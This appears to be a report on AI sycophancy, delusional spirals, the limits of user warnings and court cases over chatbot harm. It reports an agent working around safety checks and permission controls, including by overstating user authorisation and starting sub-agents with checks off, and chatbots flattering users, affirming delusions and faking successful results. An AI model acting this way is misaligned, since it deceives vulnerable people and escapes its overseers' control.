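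Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on. People approved 86% of dangerous commands in an experiment, but an engineer who knows the system and has time to study a handful of commands is doing a different job from a tester clicking through dozens. Employers can arrange that kind of careful review, but they should not assume that an approval button provides it.

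In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests do not make people safe, but notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm. This would limit the damage when both the user and auto mode fail, though an agent with less access can do less work.

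An agent may also get around the safeguard. Anthropic's internal monitoring found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks or broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with permission checks switched off. These incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. However, a user would have had no permission prompt to refuse.

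In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Its published comparison of auto mode with human reviewers covers only Claude Code, where users can often restore an earlier version of a damaged file. An email assistant can send a message to the wrong person, which users can't undo by restoring a file.

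## People the advice does not protect

Advice to users fails some people because they never hear it, and others because they lack the knowledge or money to check an answer. Some don't want an assistant to contradict them. A few do much of what the advice recommends and still end up believing something false. Better publicity would help only those who haven't heard the advice.

### People who never hear it

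James, a man in upstate New York, at first used ChatGPT like a search engine. In 2025 he spent $900 on computer equipment to free it from OpenAI, because he had come to believe that it was alive. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he recognised what had happened to him when he read a newspaper article about Allan Brooks, another ChatGPT user who had fallen into a delusion.

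Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, did not know about sycophancy when his conversations became strange in May 2025, although OpenAI had publicly withdrawn its sycophantic GPT-4o update the month before. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, notes that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" appeared at the bottom of every conversation. That disclaimer does not warn users that the chatbot's praise can be mistaken.

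Teenagers depend partly on parents and schools to pass the advice on. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites one survey in which 52% of American teenagers said they regularly used AI for companionship and another in which 13% said they used it for emotional support. The figures probably differ because the questions were worded differently. Both measure use, so they don't show how many teenagers are harmed or how many know that assistants flatter.

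Lessons like the French school workshop can help only the pupils who attend them. A company can protect teenagers who have never had a lesson by restricting its product. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended roleplay for people under 18. This protects them only if the company can tell how old they are.

### People who cannot check

People who know little about AI may be especially willing to use it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports this pattern in data from several countries and in further studies. People with lower AI literacy were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe at what it could do. They did not simply think it was more capable, so telling them that it makes mistakes may not change much. However, people who are willing to use AI do not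 necessarily believe its errors, and the studies do not show that people with lower AI literacy check its output less.

The same people may also get worse answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara added short invented biographies of the user to factual questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 tended to do worse when the biography described someone with less education or weaker English. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. These models are out of date and real users rarely introduce themselves this way, so the study doesn't show how current assistants treat such users. Developers still have good reason to test for the problem, because a user with weak English may also find it harder to check an answer against an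 English source.

Some people can't make certain checks, however well they understand AI. A blind person who asks an assistant to read the dose on a medicine bottle can't look at the label to check the reply. They can ask a sighted person or try a second app, but they may have turned to the assistant because nobody else was there.

Brooks, who had not finished high school, could read the evidence that ChatGPT gave him but couldn't judge it. ChatGPT had persuaded him that they had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. It first wrote real programs to test the idea, then pretended that they had succeeded when they made little progress. The mathematician Terence Tao, who reviewed the material for the New York Times, saw a red flag in the way it mixed technical terms with informal uses of the same words.

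Lack of money can be as much of an obstacle as lack of knowledge. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic found people asking Claude about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt. Claude generally acknowledged its limits and recommended human help, but some users said they were using it because they could not reach or afford a professional, so they could not follow that recommendation.

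Anthropic also found that 22% of people mentioned seeking support elsewhere, including from friends, family and professionals. The rest may have had other help without mentioning it, so we don't know how many relied on Claude alone. Anthropic plans to test its models on high-stakes questions with these people in mind. A developer could also train an assistant to ask for missing details before it discusses a dose, or to suggest a free clinic or helpline when the user can't pay.

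### People who do not want to be contradicted

A user who is looking for agreement has little reason to ask for counterarguments. The largest study of such conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for three ways an assistant could weaken a person's control over their own life: distorting their beliefs, making moral judgements for them, and taking over actions that ought to reflect their values, such as writing to a partner.

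One Claude model removed conversations where this was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model graded the rest from "none" to "severe". Claude's reply counted as moderate distortion of beliefs if it endorsed a questionable belief, and as severe if it confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. The grades describe the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the person did afterwards. The table gives the approximate rates Anthropic reports, including those for signs that the user was vulnerable.

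| What the grader looked for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Moral judgements left to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Personal actions left to Claude | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |

The problem was much more common in some subjects than others. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

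The reported rates of severe cases are less certain than they look. More than 95% of the grader's labels fell within one level of a human's, but this measure counts a moderate case labelled severe as agreement. Errors also distort a rate more when cases are rare. If the grader wrongly marked one in 2,000 harmless conversations as a severe distortion of beliefs, those errors would account for about two thirds of the reported rate. On the other hand, the first filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the reported rates too low.

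Conversations more often had the potential for harm when the user showed more severe signs of vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis, bereavement or isolation. Conversations with that potential were also more likely to show signs that the user had acted on a false belief or sent a message they regretted. The link between vulnerability and potential harm is a correlation, and part of it may come from the method, since the same model judged both the user's state and Claude's replies from the same transcript. For example, if a user describes being followed by spies, the user will look vulnerable and any agreement from Claude will look like a distortion.

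Users often invited the agreement by asking "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?" They usually accepted the reply and seldom checked whether it was true. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their judgement. This is fair to someone who asks Claude to write every text message to a date, but much less fair to someone in an acute crisis, whose judgement may already be impaired.

Sharma and colleagues then studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Users who showed signs of having acted against their own values gave below-average ratings, often because they regretted what they had done. One complained, "you made me do stupid things". But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average.

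People who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more challenging reply. But the pattern is still a serious problem for any plan that relies on users to report misbehaviour. Users can complain about a message that ended a relationship, but they are unlikely to report a false belief they still hold.

Anthropic concludes that changing the model probably won't solve the whole problem and that user education is "an important complement". That is reasonable for people who habitually ask Claude to make their decisions. Education offers less to people who are sure that Claude has revealed the truth to them, because they will think the warning is about somebody else.

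### Feedback between chatbots and mental illness

Mental illness can impair the abilities that the advice depends on. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) propose that a chatbot and a vulnerable user can strengthen each other's errors. A user might say, for example, that their colleagues are plotting against them. A sycophantic chatbot treats the suspicion as reasonable. The user takes this as an outside opinion and returns more certain, with more examples. The chatbot bases its next reply on the whole conversation, which now contains more evidence for the plot, including its own earlier agreement.

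Some conditions could make this worse. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence, so they may give too much weight to one agreeable reply. People with social anxiety may prefer a chatbot because it can't reject them, and then talk less with people who might disagree. Dohnány and colleagues also suspect that the unusual language of psychosis or mania can lead a model to give unusual replies, because developers have trained and tested it mostly on other kinds of text.

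Researchers tested whether a user and a chatbot can make each other more paranoid by having one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user with some degree of paranoia and another play the chatbot. In more than 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work, each side's paranoia increased the other's. But the researchers had told the chatbot how to behave, with roles that ranged from inquisitive to paranoid, and no patients took part. The simulation shows that this feedback loop can occur between two language models, which is weak evidence about people. Two of the team's psychiatrists say they have seen similar dynamics in their clinics.

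*Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that passes from one person to another. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on, and adds that most people in the reported cases have no known diagnosis. The loop can occur whatever it is called, but without diagnoses it is hard to say which patients are at risk, or whether the chatbot started an illness or became part of one that had already begun.

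Records of real conversations are consistent with the loop. Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm, or from their families, and used a model to label 391,562 messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages had features of sycophancy. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in about a third of cases.

These people came forward, many through a support group, because something had gone wrong, and the researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion. The study therefore describes what such conversations contain but not how common they are. It also has no comparison group, so it can't establish whether 80% is higher than the rate in ordinary chats.

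### Allan Brooks's reality checks

Brooks repeatedly questioned ChatGPT's claims. Eight hours after his first question, he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT said he was "not even remotely crazy". Over the next three weeks, he spent about 300 hours in the conversation and asked for a reality check more than 50 times, according to DT Next, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

Brooks also sought other opinions. He sent a screenshot to his best friend, who replied, "You might be onto something!" and soon got caught up in the excitement himself. Anthropic's advice to users includes talking to someone they trust, according to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. That works only if the other person can see the mistake. Brooks then wrote to security experts and government agencies, but only one person answered, a mathematician who asked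 for proof. ChatGPT presented the others' silence as more evidence, telling Brooks they hadn't replied because his findings were so serious.

Brooks finally described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero. Developers recommend this kind of cross-checking, so at least some of their advice can work. But his case shows that even a doubtful, persistent user can spend a long time on checks that don't work before finding one that does.

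It also mattered that Gemini had not seen the earlier conversation. When the New York Times had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 continue excerpts from Brooks's chat, both were about as encouraging as ChatGPT had been. Switching assistants probably would not have helped Brooks if he had pasted in the whole exchange. Opening a new ChatGPT conversation might not have helped either, because ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats was on by default.

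After his delusion ended, Brooks reported the episode to OpenAI. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, relays Adler's finding that the support team's replies were mostly generic or irrelevant, with advice on personalisation settings. Adler also said that OpenAI had software that could detect ChatGPT's excessive validation but had not connected it to anything that would intervene. If so, the company could have noticed the problem weeks before Brooks did. OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

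A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant, but Brooks's therapist did not consider him psychotic. Brooks had no history of mental illness, so a safeguard that covered only people with a known diagnosis would have missed him.

### Michael Lines's allegations

Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI in July 2026. The account below comes from Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). His lawyers chose the excerpts, and no court has ruled on their claims.

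Lines allegedly told ChatGPT about his diagnosis and medication in 2024. In February 2025 he had a manic episode on a flight, and on 1 March he told ChatGPT that he thought he was the son of man but could not really believe it, and that he felt lost and alone. Later in the conversation he said he was "worried that I'm just in a crazy delusion". ChatGPT allegedly called his experience a possible divine calling and told him that doubt was "part of the journey". His lawyers say it kept affirming his beliefs over the following weeks, until he attempted suicide, which he survived.

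Brinsa's *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow* reports that OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaint. Even if every quotation is accurate, the excerpts cannot prove that the chatbot caused the suicide attempt, because Lines was already ill and nobody can know how the episode would have gone without ChatGPT.

If the allegations are true, it is hard to think of advice that would have helped. Lines had disclosed his illness and correctly questioned his own beliefs, which is more than any help page asks of a user. It was then up to the model to take his doubts seriously and direct him to a doctor or someone close to him.

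Neither man's crisis coincided with the few days in late April 2025 when OpenAI's withdrawn update was live. Brinsa points out that Lines's worst exchanges came in March, before the update was released, and that Brooks's began in May, after OpenAI had restored the earlier version. The version users had after the rollback still had the fault.

### How common such cases are

Two cases can't show how often this happens. Reporters and lawyers choose cases with serious harm and detailed records. With 800 million weekly users, even a one-in-a-million event would produce 800 cases, so alarming stories could keep appearing even if the risk to each person were very low. The risk could just as well be higher, since many people will never tell their story or realise they were harmed.

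OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, which Michigan Public puts at about 560,000 people. The figure is a better guide to how many people might need an assistant that doesn't rely on their judgement than to how many ChatGPT has harmed, because some of these users would be ill whether or not they used it. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish figures that reflect well on them, which is a good reason for outside researchers to make the same estimate.

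### When protection becomes paternalism

Many people in distress want affirmation, and some say it has helped them. In the Reddit discussions analysed in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, users said that ChatGPT's supportive replies had helped them recognise abuse, quieten self-criticism and cope with autistic meltdowns. Some credited it with saving their lives. One contributor, who said they worked in mental health, praised GPT-4o for acknowledging that it takes courage to ask for help.

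These are users' own judgements of what helped, and the disempowerment study suggests that people can feel well served by a conversation that misleads them. The same Reddit study includes a user with health anxiety who asked for figures on illnesses, which the AI supplied without question, and who then became more anxious. Still, some users who value a kind reply may be right that it helps them. Someone with no supportive friends, for example, may gain a good deal from talking to a patient AI.

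An assistant can often acknowledge a feeling without endorsing the belief that comes with it. A reply to Lines could have taken his loneliness seriously without entertaining the idea that he was divine. This is harder when a woman says that her partner is abusing her and asks whether she is imagining it. Doubting her may harm a real victim, but declaring her partner an abuser would mean judging him after hearing only her side. Without making that judgement, the assistant can still help her describe what happened, explain which behaviour counts as abuse and give her a helpline number.

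Giving vulnerable people extra protection is also difficult because the developer must guess who they are. Suppose one conversation in 300 involves someone in severe difficulty, close to the rate that Sharma and colleagues found, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the others. About three quarters of the flagged conversations would then involve people who were not in severe difficulty. A developer could defend asking everyone flagged a gentle question, but refusing to continue would insult most of them and might abandon the rest.

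A disclosed diagnosis is not a reliable signal either. Lines also asked ChatGPT for recipes and weightlifting tips, and a person with bipolar disorder should be able to get that kind of help without a lecture on mental health. The worrying sign in his case was the combination of the diagnosis, the religious claims and his own fear of delusion. To notice such a pattern, an assistant may have to remember what someone said weeks ago. But his lawyers object that OpenAI used his disclosures to build a "psychiatric profile" of him, and many users would be uncomfortable with that even if the purpose were safety.

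Some measures intrude less on people's privacy. OpenAI has introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, which require no diagnosis, but a user who believes the fate of the world depends on the conversation can dismiss them. A developer could also let people choose protection in advance. Someone with bipolar disorder could, while well, tell the assistant to challenge grandiose ideas and to urge them to call a particular friend. That would respect their judgement when it is most reliable, but it would not have helped Brooks, who had no reason to expect he would need it.

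## How courts and legislators divide responsibility

Courts have begun to decide who bears the loss when an AI system misleads someone. Up to three parties may be involved. The developer trains the model. The deployer is the organisation that offers the system to its customers or staff, as an airline does with a chatbot on its website. The user reads the answer and acts on it. When someone uses ChatGPT at home, OpenAI is both developer and deployer.

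### The airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. But Air Canada did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and then could not get the refund.

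*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss. Rivers accepted all five points and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

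The fourth point matters most for user-side safeguards. The chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct rule, so Moffatt could have found the mistake with one click. Air Canada argued that the right information was available on its site, but Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one page of its site against another. Moffatt had no way of knowing which of the two was accurate. Google's users open a source cited in an AI summary in only about 1% of visits, so the opposite ruling would probably have left most customers in this position with the loss.

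Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". California has since ruled out a similar argument by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

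*Moffatt* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Other courts do not have to follow it, and Air Canada argued its case badly. The airline relied on contract terms without supplying the contract, and it did not explain to the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the answer may not have come from a language model. The decision mentions no disclaimer. A deployer that displayed "This chatbot can make mistakes" above the answer could argue that the customer should have opened the link, and *Moffatt* does not settle whether that argument would succeed.

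### The journalist who had reasons for doubt

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, warnings counted in the developer's favour. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial.

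*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) identifies three independent reasons for the ruling. One was that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. According to AEI, ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link to the complaint and had no information about the period when the suit was filed. Riehl had also seen the general disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. The ABA Journal reports that Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and never published it.

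The second reason in the order, which Goldman quotes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, concerned OpenAI's conduct. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would hallucinate. Cason answered that this would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and did not challenge an OpenAI expert who called the company's efforts to prevent such errors "industry-leading". Finally, Walters conceded that the false summary had caused no actual damage.

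OpenAI's warnings therefore helped its defence, but so did Riehl's circumstances. He had received warnings specific to his request, knew the subject as a member of the foundation's board, and had a link to the real complaint. Few users have all of these advantages. A student who had seen only the standard notice might well have believed the summary. Goldman thinks little can be learned from such a weak case, but points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, lawsuits of this kind cannot succeed.

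Goldman also sees a problem with judging OpenAI by industry standards, because the largest company partly sets them. A developer could then meet the standard by doing what it already does. To show negligence, a plaintiff will need evidence that better precautions existed, and Walters presented no such evidence.

Defamation is also an awkward test of warnings because it harms someone who was not warned. Walters saw no disclaimer before ChatGPT produced the summary and had no chance to check it. The warnings protected him only because the summary's one reader took them seriously. If other readers had ignored them and believed the accusation, his reputation would have suffered through no carelessness of his own.

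### Lawyers who file invented cases

Courts have been much stricter with lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a man suing an airline over an injury filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT said it was. Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using AI for legal work, but held the lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they filed. The fine was partly for standing by the invented cases after the court had questioned them.

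Courts are now less willing to excuse lawyers for inexperience with AI. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who wrote that ignorance of AI's risks was "no longer an excuse", fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. In *Zhang v. Chen*, a 2024 child custody dispute in British Columbia that Blanchard and colleagues cite, a court ordered a lawyer to pay costs and audit all her files after she submitted citations fabricated by ChatGPT. Lawyers in the province were thus expected to check ChatGPT's output, although in Moffatt's case, decided there the same year, customers did not have to double-check an airline's chatbot.

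Some courts are writing the duty to check citations into their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new state rule requiring filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Output from specialist products also needs checking. The library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up documents before answering.

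The strictness is easy to justify. A lawyer can look up a case in a database within minutes, is trained to read it, and charges a client for doing so. When a lawyer skips the check, much of the harm falls on other people. Judge Linda Kevins of New York, quoted by AFP, said that opponents and courts lose time and money, and that judges are harmed when bogus opinions are attributed to them.

Even so, the number of cases keeps growing. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of them, which listed 1,434 on 14 May 2026, according to Blanchard and colleagues. Vaquill AI (2026) found 2,184 on 10 October, of which 1,492 were in the United States. The database therefore grew by 750 cases in 149 days, about five a day, although some additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found later.

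Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database is mainly limited to decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It includes people who represent themselves as well as lawyers, and leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed. There is no count of all the filings prepared with AI, so the growth in cases may reflect wider use, better detection or both, and does not prove that lawyers are becoming more careless. The cases do show that some lawyers fail to check their material even though they are able to and face a professional duty and the threat of personal punishment, neither of which backs the advice on a help page.

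### A reason to check

| Case | Who used the AI | Who answered for its error | Why checking mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | An airline's customer | The deployer | The customer had no reason to doubt the airline's own website |
| *Walters* | A journalist | Nobody, since the claim failed | The journalist had specific reasons for doubt, and checked |
| *Mata* | Lawyers | The lawyers | They had a duty to check whether or not they had doubts |

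All three users could have checked, and Moffatt's check would have been the quickest. The difference lies in whether they had a reason to check, not in how hard checking was. Moffatt had less reason because Air Canada was telling its customer about its own fares, on which it was the natural authority. Riehl had more because ChatGPT had already responded that it could not read the document it then summarised. Mata's lawyers had a professional duty to check, however convincing the cases looked.

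This division of responsibility is sensible and mostly agrees with the idea of the cheapest cost avoider. Air Canada could correct its chatbot once for all its customers, and a lawyer can look up a citation more easily than a judge can sort out a false one. But this division is hard to apply when someone asks ChatGPT about a medicine. The user has no professional duty, and OpenAI is not the natural authority on the drug as an airline is on its fares. OpenAI will cite its disclaimers, and the user will reply that the answer gave no sign of being wrong.

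These cases are also little help in judging how much responsibility developers bear. Nobody sued OpenAI in *Mata* or the maker of Air Canada's chatbot in *Moffatt*, and Walters's claim had too many other problems to be a clear test. A group of lawsuits in California raises the question much more directly.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in their son's messages, and that his death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* contains separate claims for defective design and failure to warn. If the parents win on the design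 claim, a better warning alone would not have met OpenAI's obligations.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer in November 2025. Futurism quotes its argument that Raine's death resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* adds that OpenAI cited its terms of use, which forbid users to bypass safety measures, and a help page that tells them not to rely on ChatGPT's output without independently checking it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company also argued that ChatGPT had directed Raine to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had disguised his intentions to get around its safeguards.

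The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, accuses OpenAI of shifting the blame onto a teenager who used ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to behave. The family also alleges that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite concerns about the model's flattery and safety.

OpenAI's best evidence is the referrals, because they were a developer-side safeguard that operated during the conversations. A court will need the full transcripts to judge whether they were adequate, since that depends on what else ChatGPT wrote. The terms of use are a weaker defence. Product liability law in the United States generally requires manufacturers to allow for misuse they can foresee, and a rule against bypassing safeguards suggests that OpenAI expected users to try it.

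The help page is the weakest of the three. Advice to verify output protects people from false statements, but the parents' main complaint is that ChatGPT encouraged their son and validated his plans. Checking its claims elsewhere would not have addressed that. A 16-year-old in crisis is also among the people least able to act as a check on the product.

The family may still lose. They have to prove that ChatGPT's design caused the death, and OpenAI may persuade a jury that it did not or that other causes mattered more.

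The case has not reached a jury. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped it with 11 other suits for joint management and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this arrangement and the Raine family opposed it. Allan Brooks is a plaintiff in one of the other suits. The lawyers who asked for the grouping say that design features, including "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions", made users dependent.

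By 1 December 2026, 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The newest family in that report lost a 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib. His father said that Mathias would never have used ChatGPT if he had known it was risky. This is a complaint about missing warnings. A warning before first use can deter someone from starting to use a product, whereas a notice beneath the hundredth conversation comes too late to do so.

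### Product or service

The parties still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, under which a manufacturer may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) describes the body of law that would then apply to chatbots as well developed and, in some people's view, highly punitive.

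Whether AI software counts as a product can be argued either way. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American law published by the American Law Institute in 1998, defines a product as tangible personal property, but extends the term to other things that are distributed and used in a similar enough way. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI go ahead to the extent that they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Sycophancy involves both design and expression, because a tendency to agree with users comes from how the developer trained the model but reaches users only as words.

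The families can also claim negligence, which requires a failure to take reasonable care but does not require a product. The Raine complaint includes negligence claims. In March 2026, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. A ruling that ChatGPT is a service would therefore weaken the families' cases without ending them.

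### Why a warning does not excuse a bad design

American courts once gave more weight to manufacturers' warnings. Under a comment in the 1965 *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a seller could assume that people would read and obey a warning, and a product that was safe if they did so was not defective. The third *Restatement* rejected this. It treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Comment *l* to section 2 adds that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design".

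According to the comment, warnings can fail because they don't reach users, or because users are inattentive or lack the motivation to follow them. Advice about AI can fail for similar reasons. When a manufacturer can reasonably remove a risk by design, the comment requires it to do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place. Otherwise, an adequate warning is normally enough.

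The Supreme Court of Texas applied this principle in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic was badly hurt when a 16-inch tyre exploded as he tried to fit it to a 16.5-inch wheel. The tyre carried a prominent label, with a picture, that warned against doing this. The court still upheld a finding that the tyre was defective, because the manufacturer could have used a stronger design that other companies had already adopted. His failure to heed the label could count towards his share of the blame, but it did not make the design acceptable.

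Sycophancy meets some parts of this test easily. The risk was foreseeable by spring 2025 at the latest, when OpenAI withdrew an update because of it. A general disclaimer leaves most of the risk in place, judging by the weak effects in randomised trials.

Naming a better design is harder. A plaintiff in a case about 2025 cannot simply cite training methods from 2026, because the alternative must have been feasible when the company supplied the product. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored after withdrawing its update would not qualify either, because it still encouraged Brooks. An instruction in the system prompt is a better candidate. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt within hours that April, so it could have tried such an instruction earlier. The plaintiff would need to show that the instruction would have reduced the harm in a long, emotional conversation, but the AI Security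 Institute tested question reframing only in single exchanges.

A court would also weigh what users would lose under an alternative design. A model trained heavily to avoid agreeing with users may respond coldly to someone who is grieving or challenge the account of someone who really is being abused. The case for requiring a different design is therefore strong when an assistant endorses delusions and weak when it overpraises a poem. For hallucinations, the case depends on the kind of error. Developers can now prevent most invented references, so a warning is a poor excuse for failing to do so. No known design prevents every wrong answer about a lease, so a warning about the remaining errors is legitimate.

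The *Restatement* is not itself law, and states vary. In California, where the coordinated suits are, plaintiffs can prove a design defect by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the design caused the harm, in which case the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) identifies the first theory in the Raine family's case. The second helps plaintiffs who cannot see inside a model. Under the first, a flattering chatbot would no longer fall short of consumer expectations if the public came to expect chatbots to flatter.

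Product liability will also not cover most harm from sycophancy, whatever courts decide about design. It compensates for injury and property damage. Someone who loses a friend because an assistant told them not to apologise has no claim, nor do thousands of people who each suffer a little.

### State attorneys general

Public authorities can act when individuals have no legal claim worth bringing. In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test models for these faults before release, let independent auditors examine the models, and notify users exposed to harmful outputs, much as companies do after a data breach.

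Notification would reverse the usual advice by requiring the developer to find the fault and tell the user, who would not need to suspect anything. But the notice would come after the harmful reply, and a person experiencing a delusion might dismiss it. Notification would also require developers to scan private conversations.

The letter had no legal force, but several states have since gone to court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states did so on 14 October. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. They also accuse it of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", and cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that it manipulates users to keep them engaged. Their examples of harm range from encouraging delusions to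 giving poor tax advice. No court has yet tested these allegations.

If the argument about reliability succeeds, a disclaimer will not excuse a company from delivering what it advertises. Regulators have won on similar grounds before. Blanchard and colleagues cite the Federal Trade Commission's case against DoNotPay, which paid $193,000 over unsupported claims that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer. A developer could respond to such cases by toning down its advertising without changing the model, so users would be better informed but would get the same answers.

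### The European Union's liability rules

European Union legislation has settled some questions that American courts are still debating. The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and defines software, including AI systems, as a product. A developer counts as the manufacturer, as does a company that sells the system under its own name or substantially modifies it. If an organisation only uses another company's chatbot to serve customers, its liability will usually fall under national law instead, as Air Canada's did in Canada.

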